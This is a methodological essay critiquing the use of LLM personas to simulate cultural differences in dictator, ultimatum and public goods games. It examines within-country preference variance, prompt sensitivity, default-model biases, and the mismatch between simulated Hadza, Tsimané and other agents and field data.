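How much a representative agent leaves out depends on how much members of a population differ. The best evidence on this comes from the Global Preference Survey, described in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker et al., 2016). It covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries, usually around 1,000 per country, chosen to represent the national population. Interviewers asked about patience, risk taking, trust, altruism and two kinds of reciprocity (returning favours and punishing unfair treatment). To measure altruism, for example, they asked people how willing they were to give to good causes, and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros or a comparable sum in local currency. Falk and colleagues had chosen the questions because they predicted what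 people did in experiments with real money.

They then divided the total variation in each preference into two parts:

total variance = variance of the country averages + average variance within countries

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If everyone in a country gave the same answers, the within-country variance would be zero, and one representative agent per country would capture all the variation. The table gives the actual shares of variance within and between countries.

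| Preference | Between countries | Within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 93.0% |

Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, since people answer carelessly or would answer differently on another day. Falk and colleagues think this is very unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Ultimatum offers in the fifteen small-scale societies also varied mostly within groups.

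For each preference, average scores differ significantly in at least 78 percent of the 2,850 pairs of countries. But a person's country only weakly predicts their own preferences. For example, if a country's average altruism is one standard deviation above the typical country's, and altruism follows a bell curve with the same spread in both, a random person from the first country will be more altruistic than a random person from the second only about 60 percent of the time.

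When a single profile represents each people, every difference in the simulated data is a difference between profiles, apart from the randomness in the model's choice of words. Anyone who treated each run as a different person could conclude that culture largely determines what a person does with ten dollars, even though the experiment left out every other source of variation. Falk and colleagues also use the term "representative agent" for a country, but they mean an average calculated from the answers of about 1,000 people, and they can report how widely those people differ. The simulated agent is based on a summary, with no individuals whose differences could be reported.

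### One persona for each person

An obvious remedy is to replace the single profile with many personas, ideally based on real people, so that variety can come from differences between the prompts. Several research teams have tested how much of that variety appears in the answers.

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, simulated players of the ultimatum game. They used a dataset in which researchers had measured altruism, patience, dislike of inequality and other traits in 1,000 Americans, with real money at stake. They gave each of 1,000 simulated players one real person's scores on either six or 21 of these traits, along with details such as age and gender. A control group of simulated players received no persona. They set the temperature to zero, which nearly eliminated randomness, so the differences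 between answers came from the personas.

Without personas, the three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 of the 100 coins. With personas, acceptance rose more gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. The researchers measured the gap between simulated and human results with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For responders with 21 traits, this distance fell by 69 percent with GPT-4o and by 58 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

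Proposers improved much less, by 18 and 13 percent. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that this is because a responder only has to judge an offer, while a proposer has to predict someone else's reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's offers varied little even with 1,000 different personas. They bunched sharply at 50 coins, whereas without a persona the model offered 40 almost every time. The human traits and the human game results came from different groups of people, so Kitadai and colleagues could compare only distributions and could not check whether any simulated person behaved like the real one.

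Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) could make that check in *Pay What LLM Wants* because they had data on 522 Koreans in their thirties who had answered 65 questions about their background, finances, education and interest in the arts. These people had also said whether they would go to a hypothetical art exhibition and concert at the regular price, whether they would go if they could choose the price, and how much they would then pay. The researchers gave three models each person's 65 answers, in Korean, and asked the models the same questions about the exhibition and concert.

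Every model reproduced all of a person's answers in fewer than 5 percent of cases. This is a strict test, because the price had to match exactly, but the models also had trouble with yes-or-no questions. For the concert at its regular price, they were right 60 to 62 percent of the time. The group results were better. Choi and colleagues used regressions to estimate how traits such as education were related to willingness to pay, and the relationship had the same direction in the human and simulated data for 55 to 66 percent of the traits. When they added the person's real answers to earlier questions to the conversation, agreement rose to between 72 and 86 percent.

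The real Koreans named a wide range of prices, while the models' prices clustered at a few points. Adding people's real earlier answers to the prompt improved accuracy but made the clustering worse. One model, Qwen2.5, matched the exact concert price for 34 percent of the people who named one, up from 10 percent, but its prices became less varied. This may be because a model can get more exact matches by guessing a popular price more often. If so, a researcher who picks the prompt with the most correct individual predictions may end up with a less realistic population.

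The amount of information in each persona also matters. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain who had taken part in a large European survey on ageing. They made two personas for each person, one with seven demographic facts, such as age, income and marital status, and one with these facts and the rest of the person's survey answers, about 175 in all. The model, Qwen 3 14B, then answered a question that the researchers had removed from the persona.

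For each of 15 questions, they compared the simulated and human answers with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

Here p_k is the share of people who chose answer k, and q_k is the share of simulated people who did. The result is the proportion of simulated answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Across 5,461 participants, this proportion averaged 42 percent for the demographic personas and 28 percent for the fuller ones. The researchers did not remove closely related questions, which may have helped the fuller personas.

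Real people split much like the divided village when the survey asked for the chance that they would be working full-time after age 63. Many gave a low number and many a high one. The demographic personas gave many answers in the middle of the scale, where few real answers fell. The fuller personas came closer to the real split, but about a third of their answers would still have to change to match it.

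Another question was how much 2,000 euros would grow to in two years at 10 percent interest. Nearly all the demographic personas gave the correct answer, €2,420. Some of the fuller personas ignored the interest on the interest, as people often do, but as a group they were also right far more often than people, and they did not reproduce the survey's "don't know" answers.

Garzón and colleagues also simulated Americans answering a questionnaire about retirement on a scale from 1 to 7. On attitudes to the future, longer personas produced more varied answers. The standard deviation was 0.16 when the persona contained three demographic facts, 0.52 when it contained seven and 0.61 when it contained hundreds of survey answers. They had no individual human answers for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the answers varied enough. Even with the longest personas, the relationships between answers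 were too strong. Attitudes and financial knowledge explained 85 percent of the variation in retirement saving in that simulation, compared with 59 percent among people in the original study.

Garzón and colleagues used Qwen 3 14B, a small model, because the survey's privacy rules barred them from sending the data to a commercial service. But newer and larger models also produce too little variety. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten countries and territories. They sampled real respondents to the World Values Survey and turned each person's answers to ten questions about values into short sentences beginning with "You". The models then answered other survey questions, on subjects such as religion, work and trust in the police.

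For most combinations of model and country, these value personas predicted the average answer better than a country's name or demographic details did. The gains were largest for countries that probably appear less in training data, such as Ghana. The answers also varied more than with a country's name alone, but still far less than people's answers do.

Abels and colleagues therefore adjusted the spread afterwards. Raising the temperature would not have been enough, because it also moves the average. Suppose 1 means "very important" and 2 means "rather important", and the model gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. At a temperature of 2, these become 75 and 25 percent, and the average answer moves from 1.10 to 1.25. To prevent this, they added a second factor to the temperature formula:

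q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k)

In this formula, p_k is the model's original probability for answer k, r_k is that answer's number on the scale, and q_k is the adjusted probability. T controls the spread, and the researchers choose β to keep the average unchanged. After the adjustment, the simulated distributions were much closer to the human ones.

They chose T for each question based on how widely real people had differed on the other questions, so the target amount of variety comes from human data rather than the model. This adjusts the distribution as a whole and does not improve predictions about individuals.

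A realistic distribution of answers also does not guarantee realistic behaviour in an experiment. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Li measured how closely the simulated answers resembled the human ones and how accurately they predicted the effect of the treatment (what the experimenter had changed). The two measures were only weakly related, and choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. The same pattern appeared in two more experiments with 20,785 participants in total.

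These methods need detailed records of many individuals, so they would be hard to apply to the Hadza or the Machiguenga. Field researchers have recorded basic facts about their players, such as age and schooling, but these facts did not consistently explain offers in the fifteen small-scale societies. Personas built from them might give more varied answers without reproducing the differences between real players. If a researcher instead invented 100 villagers and decided how many were generous, the results would mostly reflect the researcher's own assumptions.

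## The default model: what the chatbot does without a profile

The default model is the same chatbot, GPT-3.5, playing the same games without a cultural profile. It already tends to play in certain ways, and a profile can only change those tendencies. If the agent with a Hadza profile refuses a low offer, the profile may be the reason, or GPT-3.5 may refuse low offers whatever persona it has.

### GPT-3.5 without a profile

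González Bonorino and colleagues also had the default model play the dictator and ultimatum games. In the dictator game, it refused all 100 proposals to give the other player nothing. As a proposer in the ultimatum game, it agreed most often to offer $6 of the $10. As a responder, it rejected nearly every offer of $5 or less.

The refusals of $5 are strange because turning down an equal split leaves both players with nothing, which makes no sense for someone who wants money or fairness. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that their agents' many refusals fit the prosocial tendency others have found in language models, but refusing an equal split helps nobody.

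The dictator results are hard to interpret too. The default model's refusal to give nothing suggests generosity only if it also agreed to give something. The tables in the paper's appendix don't show whether it did, because they list only the answers of the six agents with profiles. Those agents said "Yes" to fewer than 3 percent of all the proposed gifts, which ranged from nothing to the whole ten dollars, so this way of asking may lead GPT-3.5 to say "No" whatever the amount.

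The significance tests compare the six agents only with one another, so they do not test whether any profile changes the model's default behavior. The refusal rates suggest that the profiles have an effect. The default model refused close to 100 percent of offers between $1 and $3, while the six agents refused between 54 and 91 percent. Since all six refused less often than the default model, the cause could be something their prompts share, such as the word "tribe", though shared wording cannot explain why the agents differ from one another.

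### Is the default model a WEIRD person?

González Bonorino and colleagues call the default model their "WEIRD benchmark", on the grounds that most of its training text comes from Western sources. They concede that the model always gives something, which does not fit the data on students, who often give nothing.

How serious this is depends on whether the benchmark is the most common kind of student or the average student. A model simulating the most common kind should agree to give nothing, while one simulating the average student should refuse, because the average gift is well above zero. The refusals in the ultimatum game match neither benchmark, since students accept even $2 out of $10 about half the time.

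The two versions of the prompt differ in social situation as well as culture, since one has an assistant dividing money with a "player" and the other has a villager dividing it with a "tribe member". People give more to recipients they feel close to, and so do many models. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma had ten models play the dictator game 10,000 times each and varied the description of the recipient. Six of the ten gave significantly more to a friend than to a stranger, and eight gave more to a stranger they would meet after the game. Replacing "player" with "tribe member" could therefore change the answers even if the prompt contained no information about the tribe.

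### Which humans does a model resemble?

The evidence that chatbots are WEIRD by default comes mainly from surveys. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) asked one of OpenAI's GPT models the World Values Survey questions, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories. Overall, the model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

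To measure this tendency, Atari and colleagues first calculated a similarity score for each country:

s_c = correlation between the model's answers and the average answers in country c

The correlation runs across all the survey items, 262 in total. A score of 1 would mean that the model's answers rise and fall from item to item exactly as the country's averages do. The researchers then compared the scores with an existing measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States, d_c, which was available for 49 countries:

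correlation between s_c and d_c = −0.70

The farther a country is from the United States culturally, the less the model resembles its people. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity (r² = 0.49). National income and the United Nations' Human Development Index are each even more closely related to similarity (r = 0.85), so we cannot tell from these data whether the model resembles Western countries in particular or rich countries in general.

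In a second test, which did not involve opinions, the researchers gave the model sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. People in WEIRD countries tend to pair things of the same kind (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things that go together in use (hair and shampoo). The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

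A model can be closer to Americans than to anyone else and still be far from a typical American. Atari and colleagues describe the model they tested as an outlier among human populations. They also point out that companies train chatbots not to produce harmful text, which could make chatbots less like people in general. Such training might explain why a chatbot doesn't keep all the money when many students would, though nobody has tested this on GPT-3.5's answers in these games.

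Atari and colleagues warned that larger models would not necessarily be less WEIRD, because their training text would still come mostly from the same populations. In 2026, Vicario and colleagues compared moral judgments and also found the best match in WEIRD countries. Neither study included economic games, so neither shows that a default model plays them as WEIRD people do.

### Other models have other habits

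Newer models do not behave like GPT-3.5, and they differ from one another. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had four models play several games without a persona and compared them with human players from an earlier study. In the ultimatum game, it asked each model for the smallest offer out of $100 it would accept. GPT-4o named $1 in all 100 runs, whereas GPT-3.5 had refused nearly every offer up to half the stake. The form of the question may explain some of this difference, since GPT-4o had to name an amount and GPT-3.5 had to answer "Yes" or "No" to each offer.

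The choice of model can reverse the apparent effect of a profile. Suppose two models each accept 30 percent of low offers when given the same profile. If the first accepts none by default and the second accepts all, the profile appears to raise acceptance in the first and lower it in the second. González Bonorino and colleagues report that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reasoned no better in the games than GPT-3.5 did, but this does not show whether the three models made the same decisions.

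In the dictator game, GPT-4o gave exactly half every time, and three of the four models gave significantly more than people did. GPT-4o's answers also varied far less than people's, with a standard deviation that averaged 5 percent of the possible range across five tasks, compared with 23 percent for people.

GPT-4o nevertheless passed what Wang and colleagues call a Turing test in every game. The test compares an answer drawn from the model with one drawn from a human player to see which is more common among people. A model can do well by always giving a popular answer, so passing does not mean that its answers are distributed like a human population's.

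Wang and colleagues recommend leaving out personas unless the research question requires them, and treating the model as a representative member of the general population. González Bonorino and colleagues instead treat a model without a persona as representative of WEIRD people. Researchers would have to check either assumption for each model and game. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the four models' default results differed from one another in every game, so the models cannot all represent the same population.

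The way a company trains a model can also matter. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven share one pool, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for each token they contribute. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping their tokens and taking a share of what the others put in, which economists call free-riding. In this version, players could also choose each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not.

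The table shows the average contribution over 15 rounds and how often players put in five tokens or fewer, the researchers' threshold for free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% |

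The top two models do not reason at length before answering, and neither do two others that also never free-rode. o1-mini's stated reason for contributing zero was often that this maximised its own payoff. But longer reasoning did not always lead to free-riding, since o3-mini never free-rode at medium effort. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore have good evidence that some reasoning models cooperate less, but weaker evidence that reasoning is the cause. A researcher who replaced GPT-3.5 with a reasoning model would need to measure the default again before drawing conclusions about the profiles.

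### Small changes to the prompt

Even within one model, the default depends on how the researcher asks, and the format of the question can matter as much as the persona. When Wang and colleagues replaced open questions with a list of 21 options, the average answer changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task. Personas such as "a mathematician" changed it in 100 of 280 comparisons. They had the most effect on responders in the ultimatum game, where the average answer changed significantly in about half of the comparisons.

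Persona traits also don't reliably affect models the way the same traits affect people. Ma gave each simulated dictator a random age, sex, education, income and personality type, and varied features of the game such as the size of the stake. Of the 14 factors Ma examined, 12 have an effect in a known direction in human studies. Llama 3.1 405B matched that direction for ten of them and GPT-4o for only two, both features of the game. None of the personal traits significantly affected GPT-4o's gifts. Most of the models' gifts clustered at nothing and half the stake, even though the personas varied widely.

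Sometimes a persona has the opposite of the intended effect. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives no penalty and the other receives 10. Each model played ten rounds against itself, with each player given one line, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen3 cooperated more often as a selfish player than as a cooperative one at every penalty size tested, and the researchers could not establish why.

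Han and colleagues mainly wanted to test a change that should have no effect. They multiplied all the penalties in the game by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. A player who prefers a penalty of 6 to one of 10 should also prefer 0.6 to 1, yet every model's cooperation rate changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied only between 37 and 45 percent, but Grok 4.20 ranged from 27 to 91 percent. The models often moved in different directions, so averaging them hid much of the change.

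The language of the prompt also matters. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) compared English and Vietnamese prompts in repeated games. In a three-player public goods game, cooperation often fell faster in Vietnamese. With cooperative personas, GPT-4o cooperated much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the language brings cultural associations. But they also found that, in Vietnamese and with very small penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed simply to misread the numbers and try to increase its penalties instead of reducing them.

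The same research group was more cautious in the 2026 study, which used five languages. The language that produced the most cooperation differed between models, which would be odd if prompting in a language made models follow the norms of its speakers. The prompts were also not exact translations, since the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the player to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five versions as different prompts and draw no conclusions about culture.

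### Control conditions for a profile

To find out what a profile contributes, a researcher needs comparisons that change one thing at a time. The easiest is to remove only the profile and keep the wording about the tribe, the representative member and the other "tribe member". If an agent given this prompt accepts more low offers than the default model, the role wording explains at least part of the shift that all six agents showed.

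A profile also adds a few hundred words between the opening instruction and the game, which may affect the answers whatever those words say. Researchers could test this by replacing the profile with a text of the same length but no cultural content, such as a description of a region's rainfall and geology. Such a text is hard to make completely neutral, because a description of dry savannah may already suggest herders or hunters, so it would be safer to try several.

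Describing an invented people helps separate the effect of the profile from what the model learned in training. A researcher could keep the Hadza profile but change the name and any identifying details, such as Tanzania. If the agent still plays the same way, its play probably does not depend on training text about experiments with the Hadza. A researcher could also invent a whole society and write two versions of its profile that differ in one sentence, with hunters sharing meat with the entire camp in one and keeping it for their own household in the other. Any difference in offers beyond chance would then come from that sentence.

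Swapping the names of two real peoples between their descriptions shows how much the name and the description each affect an agent's decisions. The numbers in this made-up example are the share of $2 offers that an agent accepts.

| Name in the prompt | Hadza description | Machiguenga description |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 20% | 40% |
| Machiguenga | 25% | 45% |

Changing the description raises acceptance by 20 percentage points under either name, while changing the name raises it by only 5, so the agent relies mostly on the description here. If acceptance had depended mostly on the name, writing the profile would have added little.

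The researcher also needs to know how much the answers vary with changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter. Following Han and colleagues, the researcher could express a day's wage as 100 tokens instead of ten dollars, or reorder the profile's paragraphs. If such changes move acceptance by 15 points, a 10-point difference between two peoples is weak evidence that they differ.

González Bonorino and colleagues report only the comparison with the default model. Further controls would have been easy to add, since one more condition for responders takes only 1,100 short answers. The most useful addition might be a profile of a WEIRD group, such as American university students, written from a web search like the others. It would give the model the same kind of role and partner as the six agents, and researchers could check its answers against decades of data from real students.

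## Six simulated peoples compared with field data

González Bonorino and colleagues report that their agents "qualitatively resemble" real people wherever field data exist. At its weakest, this means that the simulated peoples, like real ones, differ from one another and are not purely selfish. It could also mean that they rank in the same order, so that if the Hadza refuse more offers than the Tsimané, the Hadza agent refuses more than the Tsimané agent. A still stronger claim is that agents and people make the same choices about equally often. If real responders refuse one low offer in ten and simulated ones refuse seven in ten, a researcher who used the simulation to plan an experiment would expect far too many refusals.

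An agent gave 1,100 answers in each of three roles (dictator, proposer and responder), 100 for each of the eleven splits of $10. The appendix to the late-2025 revision lists the counts, so readers can compare them with what people did in the field.

### The case for a resemblance

The six agents' answers differed by more than chance would explain in all three roles (p < 0.001), and no agent played as a purely selfish person would. The Machiguenga and the Tsimané cooperate mainly within the family, and their agents looked more self-interested than the agent for the Aché, who share meat between households. When asked to give the other player nothing, the Machiguenga agent agreed in 20 of 100 runs, the Tsimané agent in 21, and the Aché agent in three. As responders, the Hadza agent refused 77 percent of offers between $1 and $3, and the Machiguenga agent refused 54 percent. Real Hadza also refuse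 low offers much more often than real Machiguenga.

In January 2025, González Bonorino and colleagues wrote that this agreement validates the potential of language models in behavioural research. In the revision they call it an "in-sample proof-of-concept", because GPT-3.5's training data may have included the field results.

Differences between agents and a lack of pure selfishness are weak evidence that the agents have captured anything about culture, because random answers can show both. Suppose the same yes-or-no questions were answered by tossing six coins, each weighted differently. With 1,100 tosses per coin, the six sets of answers would differ significantly, and none would match those of a selfish dictator, who agrees to give nothing and refuses to give anything more.

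The result on family-level cooperation is more informative, but it shows that the agents match a description of two peoples, not how those peoples actually play. The profile probably already says that the people cooperate mainly within the family, so an agent that gives less to a stranger is probably following its prompt. We don't know whether Machiguenga dictators would also give less, because González Bonorino and colleagues found no published dictator game with them or with the Aché.

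### How much the field results vary

Field results for a single people can differ a good deal, so an agent need not match any one study closely. Gurven's *The Tsimane' Rarely Punish* reports two dictator games in the Tsimané village of Cosincho. In 2000, the average gift was 32 percent and the most common was 25 percent. In 2002, these figures were 26 and 10 percent. Only one of the twelve people who were dictators both times gave the same amount. González Bonorino and colleagues cite another Tsimané study in which the average gift was 41 percent and the most common was half.

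The Hadza results also changed between the 1998 and 2002 games compared in Marlowe's *Better to Receive Than to Give*. The average ultimatum offer fell from 33 to 26 percent, while the average dictator gift rose from 20 to 26 percent. Results also changed dramatically when a redesigned game let Hadza players take resources as well as give them, according to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* reports that players rarely shared equally when they could keep more, and many took everything.

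Given this evidence, a gap of about ten percentage points between an agent's average and a field average would be only a weak sign that the simulation is inaccurate. Behavior that no field study had observed would be a stronger sign.

The field data that González Bonorino and colleagues use for comparison also appear to contain a mistake. They put the average ultimatum offer of the Orma, herders in Kenya, at 31 percent and the most common offer at 30 percent. Henrich and colleagues, whose project ran the game, report an average of 44 percent and a most common offer of 50 percent. For the Orma dictator game, González Bonorino and colleagues give an average of 40 to 50 percent, but Henrich and colleagues put the average gift between 20 and 32 percent in all three societies that played it. The figures for the two games may have been swapped. The revised paper groups the Orma with the Machiguenga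 as people who make low offers, although the Orma were among the more generous of the six peoples.

### The dictator game

The table shows how often each agent said "Yes" as a dictator, next to the most common gift in the field.

| People | Most common gift in the field | Agent agrees to give $0 (of 100) | Agent agrees to give $5 (of 100) | All "Yes" answers (of 1,100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimané | 25% (2000), 10% (2002) | 21 | 3 | 46 |
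| Machiguenga | no data | 20 | 4 | 44 |
| Orma | 50% | 11 | 4 | 35 |
| Hadza | 10% (1998), 0% (2002) | 7 | 2 | 36 |
| Aché | no data | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Yanomami | no data | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The six agents together agreed to 178 of 6,600 proposed splits, or 2.7 percent. Each agent turned down the equal split at least 96 times out of 100, including the Orma agent, although half was the most common gift among real Orma. An agent that says "No" to all eleven splits has not divided the money, so these counts are not a distribution of gifts.

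The question's ambiguous wording may partly explain these results. The prompt proposes a gift of "at most" a certain sum, "leaving you with" the rest. Taken literally, "at most $8" allows a gift of $3, so a dictator who wants to give $3 should accept every limit from $3 upwards, and "Yes" answers should become more common as the sum rises. But "leaving you with" makes the proposal sound like an exact split, in which case "Yes" answers should peak at the amount the dictator prefers to give. The counts of "Yes" answers follow neither pattern.

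The prompt also omits what happens if the dictator refuses, so a selfish agent could say "No" to $5 hoping to keep all $10. A proposal to give "at most $0" is the least ambiguous, since only one gift satisfies it, and it received 63 of the 178 "Yes" answers.

With the same profiles and model, the agents agreed far more often in the ultimatum game, where they were simply asked whether they would offer a given sum. As proposers, they said "Yes" 1,318 times out of 6,600, or 20 percent. This does not prove that the wording caused the low counts in the dictator game, because the games also differ in other ways, such as the proposer having to consider a refusal. Rerunning the dictator game with the question "How much would you give?" would be an easy way to test whether the wording was responsible.

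Even if the answers about giving nothing are the most trustworthy, they do not match the field data. Henrich and colleagues reported that every Tsimané dictator in 2000 gave something, while giving nothing was common among the Hadza. In 2002 it was the most common Hadza choice. Yet the Tsimané agent agreed to give nothing three times as often as the Hadza agent, a statistically significant difference. Tsimané dictators were less generous in 2002, when half of them gave 20 percent or less, so the contradiction is somewhat weaker for that year. This comparison is still the only direct test of the claim about family-level cooperation that the dictator data allow, and it does not support the claim.

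### Offers in the ultimatum game

The agents were more willing to agree when they were proposers, and they usually agreed to generous offers. The field figures in the table are from Henrich and colleagues' 2005 paper. Where the table lists two offers, the first was more common.

| People | Average offer in the field | Most common offers in the field | Offer the agent agreed to most often | Agent agrees to offer half |
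|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 40% | 60% (51 of 100 runs) | 29 of 100 |
| Orma | 44% | 50% | 60% (63) | 42 |
| Tsimané | 37% | 50%, 30% | 60% and 70% (38 each) | 30 |
| Hadza | 33% | 20%, 50% | 60% (65) | 40 |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 15%, 25% | 60% (75) | 56 |
| Yanomami | no data | no data | 50% and 60% (15 each) | 15 |

Every agent's most common offer was $6, more than half the stake, though for two agents another amount was equally common. None of the five peoples with field data most often offered more than half. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It is also too large to be explained by the usual variation between field studies, because the later games produced lower offers. In 2002, the most common offer was 20 percent among the Tsimané of Cosincho and 10 percent among the Hadza.

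The order of the peoples does not match either. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of peoples and d is the difference between a people's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1. If we rank the five peoples by their average offer in the field and the five agents by how often they agreed to offer half, the squared differences add up to 34 and ρ is −0.7. The Machiguenga made the lowest offers of the five, but their agent agreed to offer half most often. The Aché made the highest offers, and their agent agreed least often.

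This ranking favours agents that often say "Yes", as the Machiguenga agent did. One can correct for that by averaging only the offers each agent agreed to. With this correction, ρ is zero. The five averages fall between 55 and 58 percent, whereas the field averages run from 26 to 48 percent. Five peoples are too few for a precise estimate of the correlation, but these results give no evidence that the profiles put them in the right order.

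A proposer might offer $6 to avoid having a smaller offer refused. To test this explanation, we can pair each proposer with the responder from the same people. The Hadza responder accepted $5 in 83 of 100 runs and $6 in 54. Against it, a proposer would earn an average of $4.15 by offering $5 (0.83 × 5) and $2.16 by offering $6 (0.54 × 4). For each of the six agents, some smaller offer would have earned more on average than an offer of $6. Against the Machiguenga responder, the most profitable offer was $1.

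Marlowe offers a possible reason why a Hadza profile might make a model too generous. People in a Hadza camp have to share food because they can rarely hide it, and they often hide certain foods when they can. Money, unlike most food, can be hidden. A profile that mentions only communal sharing would leave out this difference.

### Refusals in the ultimatum game

Responders provide the best evidence for a resemblance but also show the largest gaps. For the field refusals in the table, a low offer is 20 percent or less.

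| People | All offers refused in the field | Low offers refused in the field | Agent refuses $1 to $3 | Agent refuses $5 | Agent refuses $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 | 77% | 17% | 17% |
| Aché | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 | 73% | 39% | 31% |
| Orma | 2 of 56 | none made | 72% | 46% | 42% |
| Tsimané | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 | 68% | 41% | 44% |
| Machiguenga | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 | 54% | 43% | 39% |
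| Yanomami | no data | no data | 91% | 63% | 62% |

The agents refused most low offers, while real people in every group except the Hadza refused almost none. The comparison is weak for the Aché and the Orma, because real proposers almost never made them low offers. It is stronger for the Tsimané, who accepted every offer even though nearly half were 30 percent or less. It is also stronger for the Machiguenga, who refused only one offer even though more than three-quarters were below 30 percent.

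Part of the gap could come from the strategy method, which these field studies did not use. When Marlowe switched to the strategy method in 2002, 77 percent of Hadza responders refused offers of 10 percent or less. When their answers were applied to the offers actually made, 65 percent of those offers were refused, up from 24 percent in 1998. Marlowe suggests that the Hadza may find it easier to refuse a range of possible offers than a single actual one.

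Gurven also used the strategy method in 2002, with 33 Tsimané responders, so the results can be compared directly with the simulation. All 33 accepted every offer of 20 percent or more, and only one refused 10 percent. The Tsimané agent refused 86 percent of $1 offers, 63 percent of $2 offers and 41 percent of $5 offers. Twelve of the 33 people said they would accept an offer of zero, which the agent accepted in only two of 100 runs. The strategy method therefore cannot explain the gap for the Tsimané.

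The Hadza agent came much closer to the field data on the same comparison. It refused $1 in 87 percent of runs, while 77 percent of Hadza people refused offers of 10 percent or less. This is probably the closest match in the results. But every agent except the Machiguenga one refused $1 at least 80 percent of the time, so the match may come from the model's general tendency to refuse low offers, which happens to fit the Hadza.

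Hadza players are also unusual in making low offers and refusing often, a pattern Henrich and colleagues link to reluctant sharing. The Hadza agent refuses often too, but it does not make low offers.

The order of the refusal rates gives limited support to the profiles. The Hadza refused most often in the field, and the Hadza agent refused most often among the five agents with field data, but a random order would also put it first one time in five. The other field rates range only from 0 to 5 percent, so their order means little. The Aché agent refused almost as often as the Hadza agent, although real Aché never refused.

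González Bonorino and colleagues state in the text that the Hadza agent refused significantly more low offers than both the Machiguenga and the Tsimané agents (p < 0.05). Their pairwise table shows a significant difference for the Machiguenga but not for the Tsimané, where p is 0.21 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.31 after. It also shows none between the Hadza agent and the Aché or Orma agents.

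The table may understate the evidence, because it averages the counts for $1, $2 and $3 and so treats each agent's 300 answers as 100. With all 300, the uncorrected p-value for the comparison between the Hadza and the Tsimané falls to between 0.02 and 0.03. Either way, the test compares two prompts, not two samples of people.

The refusals of large offers are the hardest to reconcile with any human motive. The agents refused the entire $10 in 17 to 62 percent of runs. Some real people refuse generous offers, as the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea did, but the field data show no such pattern for any of the five simulated peoples they cover. The agents' stated reasons do not explain the refusals either. The Hadza agent objected to $6 because it would receive more than the proposer. That objection should apply even more to $10, yet the agent accepted $10 in 83 runs and $6 in only 54.

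### How the authors explain the gaps

González Bonorino and colleagues accept that the high refusal rates may reflect a limitation of the agents, but also suggest that the profiles may be more up to date than the field data. Henrich and colleagues ran most of their games in the late 1990s, and a profile written from recent web pages may describe a people with larger settlements and closer ties to markets. González Bonorino and colleagues think such a people would play more like WEIRD populations, while members of close-knit, cooperative societies might accept low offers to keep the peace.

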